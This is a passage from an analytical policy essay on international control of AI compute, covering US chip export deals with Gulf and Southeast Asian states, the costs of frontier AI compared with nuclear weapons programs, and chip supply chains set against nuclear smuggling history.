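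By then G42 was already cutting its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. It sold its shares in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. According to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), G42 had agreed with the American government to stop working with China altogether in exchange for advanced chips.

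Few chips reached the UAE at first, and those went to Microsoft. The company said in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there. That is about 6,800 H100-equivalents.

In its final days, the Biden administration had also tried to limit how much compute most countries could buy. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let eighteen close allies buy freely and almost completely barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Countries in between, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore, could each import about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more for approved companies. Officials would normally refuse orders large enough to train frontier models, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),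 the Commerce Department's export control office, explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it wanted to prevent the "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters".

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. That week, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and agreed to let the UAE buy far more chips.

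### What Washington approved and what arrived

The 2025 agreement allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with only a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The UAE promised to match its spending on American AI infrastructure in the region with investment in the United States. If American companies operate most of the other chips, as the two governments planned, they could cut off a customer without anyone seizing hardware. The arrangement is a little like the supervised chips that Scher and colleagues would offer, except that nobody supervises the size of the training runs.

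In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The first chips under the agreement reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit. G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and other American companies. In mid-November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year". Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, though its expansion includes a data centre in the United States, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

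Washington then dropped the licence requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July rule, lets the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies import AI chips without a licence. The rule doesn't limit the number of chips or what the buyers may train. But G42 and Core42 lose this exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or BIS approves them again. Pakistan similarly depended on repeated approval in the 1980s, when it kept its aid because presidents went on certifying it. G42 has the other option of becoming American, but that is a lot to ask of a company so close to a ruling family. It seems to be considering a step in that direction. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street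 Journal report that G42 may sell shares to American investors.

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, had just announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips when it received approval for 35,000 GB300s, on the same day as G42. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes a further agreement in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips, with the first due by the end of the year.

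### The models they train

Both Gulf states train their own models, and the UAE has already exceeded the draft treaty's limit. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The institute used 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon.

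Buyers that gave up Chinese hardware could still use Chinese software. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Humain's main model, ALLaM, specialises in Arabic and had 34 billion weights in its 2025 version. These models were well behind the best American ones, but the UAE's ambitions may be growing. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao called frontier open models "essential" when G42 joined an alliance for open AI models in July 2026.

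### Malaysia's permits and Chinese tenants

Malaysia's data centres have concerned Washington because many of their customers are Chinese. Washington had also pressed Malaysia to track Nvidia chips more closely, since smugglers were taking some of them on to China. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

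The permit applies only when a chip crosses the border, so a Chinese company that rents servers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, doesn't need one. American rules had a similar gap. Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips from somebody else, although BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq, that they need a licence to receive them even in a third country such as Singapore or Malaysia.

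### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States issued an interim final rule targeting remote access to GPUs. The rule took effect immediately, but the public can comment until January. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the two main changes.

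Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them. Amazon can therefore keep receiving chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, while sales to a Malaysian competitor there require one.

The second change applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined compute provided to all such customers. Data centres networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.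 Taking on Chinese customers after buying the chips can also require a licence.

BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit works out as

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

These would have cost about $24 million at 2025 prices. The table compares the limit with other amounts of compute and shows how long each would take to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. One GB300 equals 2.5 H100s in the table.

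| Compute | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for Chinese customers at one data centre | 760 | 39 days |
| The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 14 days |
| Diffusion Rule's basic limit for the UAE, 2025–27 | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| G42's approval of November 2025 | 88,000 | 8 hours |
| A year's imports under the UAE agreement, if all GB300s | 1.25 million | 34 minutes |

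A Chinese company could no longer rent a cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3 unless someone had a licence. It could still rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. This setup would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for small experiments or for running a finished model. 760 H100s are also 47 times as many as Scher and colleagues would permit outside monitored sites.

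Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This threat works best on operators that plan to keep buying chips, since the ones they already own will run for years. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the government's response that it does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warns that the rule could end the region's data centre boom. The rule is so new that nobody knows how many operators will turn Chinese customers away.

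If conditions on chip sales stop buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia from supplying China with compute, the United States will have used its power over small buyers to hold back a large one. China can ignore an American demand to stop training frontier models, but a Malaysian data centre that needs next year's Nvidia chips has much less freedom to keep providing that compute.

### How much the buyers gave up

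G42 gave up a supplier, some investments and perhaps, by next April, its independence from American law. In return it got access to much better chips than Huawei could sell it. Malaysia accepted more paperwork, which is a small burden unless its companies profit from smuggling. Losing Chinese tenants would hurt Malaysia more, and Washington is demanding their removal through the companies that sell the chips, without waiting for Malaysia to agree.

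In the earlier formula, V was only the value to the UAE of keeping Chinese equipment and partners, while B was a large supply of chips it could not get elsewhere. Such an offer should work even if the buyer doubts that it will last. South Korea faced a harder choice in 1975 because it had to give up the plant that would have made its plutonium.

### Sellers who need the buyers

The Gulf states also have things Washington wants. In the July rule, the US government praises the UAE for its help in the war with Iran and values its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Easier exports also create revenue for American technology companies (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). OpenAI, one of the eight companies on the list, is reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion with investors that include Gulf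 funds (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

Under the July rule, BIS will also look favourably on chip licences involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that had used a digital currency from a Trump family business to make a $2 billion investment. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Whatever the motive for the rule, a country that can offer this much is in a stronger bargaining position than its lack of chip factories suggests.

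Chinese suppliers also limit American leverage, though only weakly for now. Huawei has tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, according to ServerNews. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of them, but withdrew the statement the next day. Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. If its output grows by 2030 as much as it does in Epoch AI's optimistic case, a government that dislikes American conditions will be able to buy from Huawei instead.

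American policy has also changed too often for buyers to plan around it. In less than two years, the UAE went from a limit of about 50,000 H100s to licence-free imports for its leading company. Singapore and Malaysia escaped the same limit in 2025 and came under new licensing rules eighteen months later. Congress is considering several bills on chip exports and may tighten the controls again. The agencies also disagree. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it made the unusual remark that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. On 16 November Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restricting Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A buyer that expects the rules to change can wait, or import as much as possible while it can.

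### The demand nobody has made

The United States has never asked the UAE or Saudi Arabia to stop training frontier models in return for chips. The Diffusion Rule would have made such models harder to build by rationing compute, but Washington dropped it before anyone could see how the Gulf states would react. Their response to a demand to stop training is hard to predict from their concessions over Huawei.

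Whether dependent buyers would accept conditions on chip sales probably depends on what they want AI for. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. A country can sell such services using existing models, so a coalition that offered chips for this purpose might get the UAE to accept a limit on training. If the country's rulers instead wanted a frontier model of their own, accepting the limit would mean giving up what they had bought the chips to do.

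Before delivery, a coalition can make the sale of chips conditional on inspections and a limit on training. If G42 receives everything Washington approved in November 2025, it will have enough compute to exceed the draft treaty's cap in a working day, and cutting off further sales would not take those chips away.

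## What frontier AI costs compared with a nuclear weapon

The American company Anthropic now spends more on computing every month than South Africa or North Korea seems to have spent developing nuclear weapons. A poor state should therefore find frontier AI harder to afford than the bomb, especially if sanctions raise the price. But Scher and colleagues set the limit in their draft treaty far below the frontier, and a government could break it for about a million dollars.

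### Four nuclear programs

The Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts its cost at $2.2 billion over five years, with peak-year spending equal to 0.4% of American output. The total is $30 billion to $45 billion in today's money, depending on how one adjusts for wartime prices.

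According to a Brookings study, about 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Nobody knew which way of making the material would work, so the army built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as plutonium reactors. The study leaves out $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews, as well as the development of the B-29 bomber itself, which cost more than the bombs.

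Later programs could choose a method that already worked. South Africa enriched uranium and had built six bombs by 1989. President F. W. de Klerk later put the cost at about 800 million rand, which was $250 million at the 1993 exchange rate, or nearly $600 million today. The rand had been worth much more when South Africa spent most of the money, so the true dollar cost may be two or three times as high. The figure also depends on how much of the enrichment plant's cost is counted, because the plant also made fuel for a research reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security calls the total a tiny fraction of the defence budget. At its peak, the program could make one or two weapons a year.

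The evidence on Pakistan is weaker. A. Q. Khan claimed that his enrichment laboratory never spent more than about $25 million a year, and fifteen years at that rate would cost a little over $1 billion in today's money. But Khan liked to boast of his thrift, and his figure leaves out the rest of Pakistan's nuclear program and the help from China.

South Korean government researchers have estimated that North Korea's nuclear program cost $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion in total, excluding missiles. The same work would cost more in a country that had to pay normal wages. ICAN, a disarmament campaign, estimates that North Korea spent $856 million on nuclear weapons in 2023 alone, but it assumes that they take up a fixed share of the country's military budget.

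### What the leading AI companies spend

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of H100 time, worth $490 million. Newer models have probably cost more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which cover only some models, and the most expensive run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a leading model released a year after Grok 4 would have cost about $1.7 billion to train.

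The final training run is only a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, less than 10% of it on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If xAI's spending followed a similar pattern, the computing used to develop Grok 4 cost $2 billion to $5 billion. Staff costs are additional, and in 2024 Epoch AI put them at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

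According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. A state that wanted only to train models would need less, because it would not have to run them for customers as these companies do.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the most complete public cost estimate for a Chinese data centre, at $6.4 billion so far, rising to a projected $13.3 billion in early 2028. An American data centre using a gigawatt of power, about six times as much as Horinger's chips use now, costs $38 billion to build.

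The table puts the nuclear and AI figures on one scale.

| Project | Cost in today's dollars | Share of national income | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $30–45 billion | 0.4% in the peak year | The bombers |
| South Africa's six bombs | $0.6–1.8 billion | Under 0.1% a year | Possibly part of the enrichment plant |
| Khan's laboratory in Pakistan | About $1 billion | Under 0.1% a year | Other agencies, Chinese help |
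| North Korea's nuclear program | $1.1–1.6 billion | 3–5% of one year's income, over decades | Missiles |
| Training Grok 4 | $0.5 billion | 0.002% | Experiments, staff |
| Horinger data centre | $6.4 billion | 0.03% | Running costs |
| Anthropic's computing for a year | $40 billion | 0.1% | Most salaries |
| Five American companies' investment, 2026 | Over $700 billion | 2% | Running costs, staff |

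The last row comes from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and covers spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Part of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but the total is more than five times what the United States would spend in a year if it devoted to AI the share of economic output that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Epoch AI has used that share to imagine a national AI project.

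### What five governments could afford

The next table compares two of these costs with the budgets of five states. Incomes and budgets are round figures for 2025, and the budgets include local government spending where it is large. Iran's figures are the least certain because its currency has collapsed. North Korea does not publish a usable budget, so the table uses its national income instead, and its percentages are therefore minimums.

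| State | National income | Government budget | A data centre like Horinger, share of budget | Anthropic's computing for a year, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | $32 billion | Unknown | At least 20% | At least 125% |
| Iran | $350 billion | $50 billion | 13% | 80% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1.3 trillion | $350 billion | 2% | 11% |
| France | $3.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion | 0.3% | 2% |
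| China | $20 trillion | $4 trillion | 0.2% | 1% |

North Korea could not afford a leading AI company's computing even if its people went without food. Iran could build something like Horinger over several years if it cut much of its other spending, but it could not keep pace with Anthropic. Saudi Arabia could keep pace with Anthropic for about half of what it spends on its armed forces.

France could afford to compete too but has not tried to on this scale. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for as many as seven large AI data centres across all its members, and hopes private investors will add €20 billion. The combined €30 billion would be less than Anthropic alone spends on computing in a year. The cost is small for China. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, reports that China already spends about 0.4% of its national income, or roughly $80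 billion a year, on data centres.

### Sanctions as a price increase

A state that cannot buy American chips may still be able to buy Chinese ones, in which case an embargo makes computing more expensive but does not cut it off. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 costs twice as much but does almost seven times as many calculations a second, so it provides about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. The two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, but memory speed matters more for running a model than for training one. Nvidia's better software probably widens its advantage in practice.

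If a project needs $10 billion of Nvidia chips, the same computing would cost $34 billion with Huawei chips. The extra $24 billion is about 0.1% of China's national income and less than a third of what the country spends on data centres each year. For Iran, it is close to half the government's budget and almost 7% of national income, about as much as the economy shrank in 2012 when the oil embargo took effect.

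Servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning and running a data centre, so if only their price rose 3.4-fold, the total would rise about 2.4-fold. But weaker chips also need more buildings and electricity for the same computing power. Excluding cooling, Horinger's hardware draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a real H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.4. The total cost would therefore probably rise between 2.4-fold and 3.4-fold.

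The earlier formula left out the price of the project. With it included, a government goes ahead when

p × V > m × K + q × C

K is what the project would cost without an embargo, and m is the factor by which the embargo raises it. The government with a modest prize and doubtful senders expected to gain $50 billion and lose $30 billion to sanctions. If the project costs $10 billion, the total expected cost is $40 billion and the government still builds. If the embargo makes the project 3.4 times as expensive, the total rises to $64 billion and the government doesn't build. The extra $24 billion would matter little to a government that expects to gain $5 trillion, provided it could raise the money. North Korea could not, however large the expected gain.

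Smuggling would lower the penalty, m. A buyer who cares only about computing speed should be willing to pay up to $135,000 for a smuggled B300, because Huawei chips with the same total speed would cost that much. If smugglers charge less, m falls. Chinese exporters raised the prices they charged Russia for controlled goods by 87%, and a similar premium on chips would make m only about 1.9.

The penalty could also be far higher than 3.4 for every state except China. Huawei has few chips to export, so Iran, for example, might not find any it could afford.

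### The cost of breaking the limit

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars by working out how many chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the rental price. To reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an H100 that runs at 40% of its top speed needs

10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 702,000 hours

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and some slower models. At that price, the run would cost about $1.1 million. Denain and Wu more cautiously assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Rental prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage in which H100 rental prices rose by 40%.

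An outside state probably could not rent chips from a company in a member country, but it could finish the run in under ten months with 100 H100s of its own. Those would have cost about $3 million in 2025, or 3.4 times the cost of renting, and the difference would not stop any government. North Korea stole about 1,800 times the rental cost in 2025.

A run of that size would not produce a leading model. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and newer models outperform both. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more capable.

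| Aim | Cost of computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lead the world for a year | $5 billion in 2024, much more now | OpenAI's research and development |
| Follow the leaders for a year | $141–216 million | MiniMax and Z.ai, 2024–25 |
| Train one model at the treaty's limit | $1–6 million | Rented H100s |
| Reach the limit on further training of an existing model | $0.1–0.6 million | A tenth of the row above |

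### Why following keeps getting cheaper

Followers save money because they can copy what has worked. They can read the leaders' papers, distil the leaders' models, or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments and therefore to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds. Later nuclear programs had a similar advantage over the Manhattan Project, but each still had to make its own uranium or plutonium.

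A state trying to catch up in AI can skip the most expensive step by downloading a finished model. Brookings notes that Chinese models close to the frontier cost very little, which gives others less reason to build their own. In October 2026 the open-weight model that was best at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A regime could stop companies from publishing new weights, but it could not recall the copies people already have.

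Matching an existing model also gets cheaper each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold a year, and since 2023 each dollar has bought 49% more chip performance each year. If both trends continue, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. A model that cost $490 million to train in 2025 would cost around $110 million a year later, $25 million after two years and a little over $1 million after four. On these assumptions, a state that pays 3.4 times as much for computing can offset the extra cost by waiting ten months.

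The cost of running models has been falling too, though researchers disagree about how fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold yearly fall and attributes part of it to competition between companies. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks prices across the whole market and finds that, adjusted for quality, they only about halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text before they answer. Roodman's measure better fits a state that wants one fixed ability, since that state can use the cheapest model that has it. A state that always wants the best available model should expect its costs to fall much less.

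A regime would probably slow these savings, since its members would restrict research on algorithms and might make fewer new chips. But while the frontier stood still, every outside state could catch up for less than the leaders had spent. To go further, towards superintelligence, a state would have to pay for its own experiments. Experiments took most of the computing budget at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied. An embargo that triples the price of computing could make that stage unaffordable for Iran, but China could still pay for it.

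The coalition would also have to decide how to punish a breach that cost a million dollars. Few governments would believe a threat to impose the same sanctions as for a $40 billion project. But if the coalition ignored small breaches, several states could catch up with the old frontier before anyone acted.

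## Imported parts: AI chips compared with nuclear materials

A government that can afford frontier AI still needs someone to sell it the chips. Nuclear programs depended less on willing sellers. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could mine, make or smuggle most of what a bomb required, and a state needs to succeed at that only once. Only a few companies can make the main parts of an AI chip, and a frontier project needs better chips every few years.

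### From ore to a bomb

Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and all three countries have mined their own. Five or six tonnes is enough for one bomb, but engineers must first enrich it. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier, unwanted atoms towards the wall. Each centrifuge changes the mixture only slightly, so the gas has to pass through long chains of them. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes roughly 5,000 centrifuges of Pakistan's first model or 1,000 of its second. The 10,000 advanced centrifuges that Libya ordered could have enriched enough for about ten bombs a year.

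The other route, through plutonium, needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant. North Korea modelled its Yongbyon reactor on one that Britain had opened in 1956 and described publicly. The Yongbyon reactor runs on natural uranium, so North Korea could make plutonium without enriching uranium.

### How the Khan network got round the controls

In the 1970s exporting countries mainly restricted complete nuclear plants and equipment built specially for them. A. Q. Khan's buyers therefore ordered parts. In 1978 a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson sold Pakistan inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. The buyers said the inverters were for a textile mill. Britain then restricted inverter exports, so Pakistan ordered components in Canada to build its own inverters.

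By 1987 Khan's associates were selling as well as buying, and Iran became their first known customer for centrifuge designs and parts. North Korea and Libya followed. For Libya's order, the network divided the work among countries that Western governments watched less closely. A Malaysian factory machined aluminium parts, Turkish workshops supplied motors and power supplies, and a South African company built the pipework. Traders in Dubai handled the shipping. Few of these parts looked suspicious on their own, and the Malaysian company said it thought it was supplying the oil and gas industry.

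Libya never got its enrichment plant running. Iran did, because it learned to make centrifuges itself, although it took almost twenty years to get from its first purchase to large-scale enrichment. North Korea also learned to make them, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Iran and North Korea still had to import some special materials, but refusing to sell them centrifuges no longer had any effect.

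### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia or another American company usually designs the leading AI chips. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, using EUV machines from ASML, and mounts each one beside high-bandwidth memory from one of three firms. The table gives each supplier's share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, where a figure exists. TSMC's share comes from *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and the memory shares come from *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026).

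| What the project needs | Main suppliers | Share | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, then other American firms | The vast majority | United States |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Taiwan |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, with German mirrors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | South Korea, United States |
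| Electricity, buildings, engineers | Many | – | Most middle-sized countries |

TSMC's 72.5% covers chips of every kind, including those in phones. Its share of AI processors is higher, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that almost all of them come from only a couple of plants. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung and China's SMIC far behind in contract chipmaking, at 5.9% and 5.4%. In high-bandwidth memory, the brokerage Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix by revenue in the third quarter, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Both companies are South Korean, so a coalition needs the same governments whichever one leads.

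Most countries could supply the other inputs themselves. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, which one medium-sized gas power station can provide. Engineers are scarcer, but they can move, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip a banned project anywhere.

Khan's methods have worked on AI chips too. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's shell companies. But an AI project needs far more smuggled goods than a centrifuge plant. Libya paid Khan at most $200 million for its plant. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in over $40 billion of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, ten times its Chinese supply, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as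 Nvidia.

Nobody seems to have smuggled an EUV machine. Each is the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tons and needs constant maintenance. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told ASML it feared one had reached China (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). ASML answered with a list of the serial number, customer and location of all 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in mainland China. No government could compile such a list for the world's supply of aluminium tubes. American officials never showed any evidence for their claim, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *担心EUV光刻机流到中国！荷兰将中国半导体列为极高风险* (2026).

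### Plutonium lasts and chips age

Weapons plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, and enriched uranium lasts far longer. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium cores of most American warheads would last at least a century. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990 and still has most of their uranium. Modern warheads need some fresh material, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of twelve years, but a simple bomb works without it.

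AI chips wear out, though the MIRI team doesn't say how fast. Some evidence comes from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which faults in the chips or their memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing 9% of its H100s a year. The true loss was probably lower, because engineers can often restart or repair a faulty chip.

Chips also become outdated. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, is an eighth as fast as its best chip of 2025, by the speeds Blablová and Rahman list. The computing power of leading clusters has grown even faster. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that it rose about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

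The table shows a hypothetical embargo that begins when a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $3 billion in 2025, and the largest cluster elsewhere has a million. The state then loses 9% of its chips a year, while the largest cluster elsewhere grows 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, the largest cluster elsewhere instead stays at a million, and better algorithms triple what the state can do with each chip every year.

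| Years after the embargo | Chips still working | Largest cluster elsewhere | State's share if others keep growing | State's share if others stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 91,000 | 2.5 million | 3.6% | 27% |
| 2 | 83,000 | 6.3 million | 1.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 75,000 | 16 million | 0.5% | 200% |
| 4 | 69,000 | 39 million | 0.2% | 560% |

If other countries keep building, the embargoed state falls too far behind to compete within two or three years. The growth rate makes little difference. Even if the largest cluster only doubled each year, which is close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia's output through 2028, the state's share would fall below 1% in the third year.

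Wear explains very little of that decline. After four years the state still has more than two-thirds of its chips, but the largest cluster has grown 39-fold. A regime that stopped its members from building bigger clusters would remove the main reason old chips become useless. The state in the last column passes the largest cluster elsewhere in the third year without importing anything. Threefold progress is probably too much to expect of an isolated country, because much of the world's research would have stopped. At 50% a year, the same state would need more than seven years to catch up.

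The comparison with plutonium also depends on the state's goal. A company that sells AI has to keep up with its rivals, but a government that wants a particular capability can train a model once and keep the weights indefinitely. A state seeking superintelligence would also need to succeed only once if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could end the contest.

### Ways around the suppliers

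A state that expects an embargo can buy early, as Chinese firms did with memory chips. China has also stockpiled hundreds of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the older kind that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). A stock of machines undermines an embargo more than a stock of chips does, because a factory can keep making chips as long as it has spare parts and materials.

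Renting computing power is easier to stop. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A coalition that included the United States could therefore close most of the rental market to a sanctioned state by regulating these five companies, although the companies would still have to detect customers who used front companies.

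A state with stolen or published weights can skip training, and running one copy of a model takes very few chips. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision. The draft treaty would let anyone keep sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a state could run the model without exceeding that limit. The embargo would still matter if the state wanted to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies as AI researchers, because either would take a large cluster.

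### China's own EUV machine

China is the only country trying to reproduce the entire chain. It has made the most progress with ordinary memory. CXMT, its largest memory maker, earned 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). DRAM is the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. China also began producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026).

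EUV is much harder. ASML's machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focus it with mirrors that take the German firm Zeiss months to make. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it under false names, with Huawei coordinating thousands of people across the country. They salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries, much as Khan's buyers did. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

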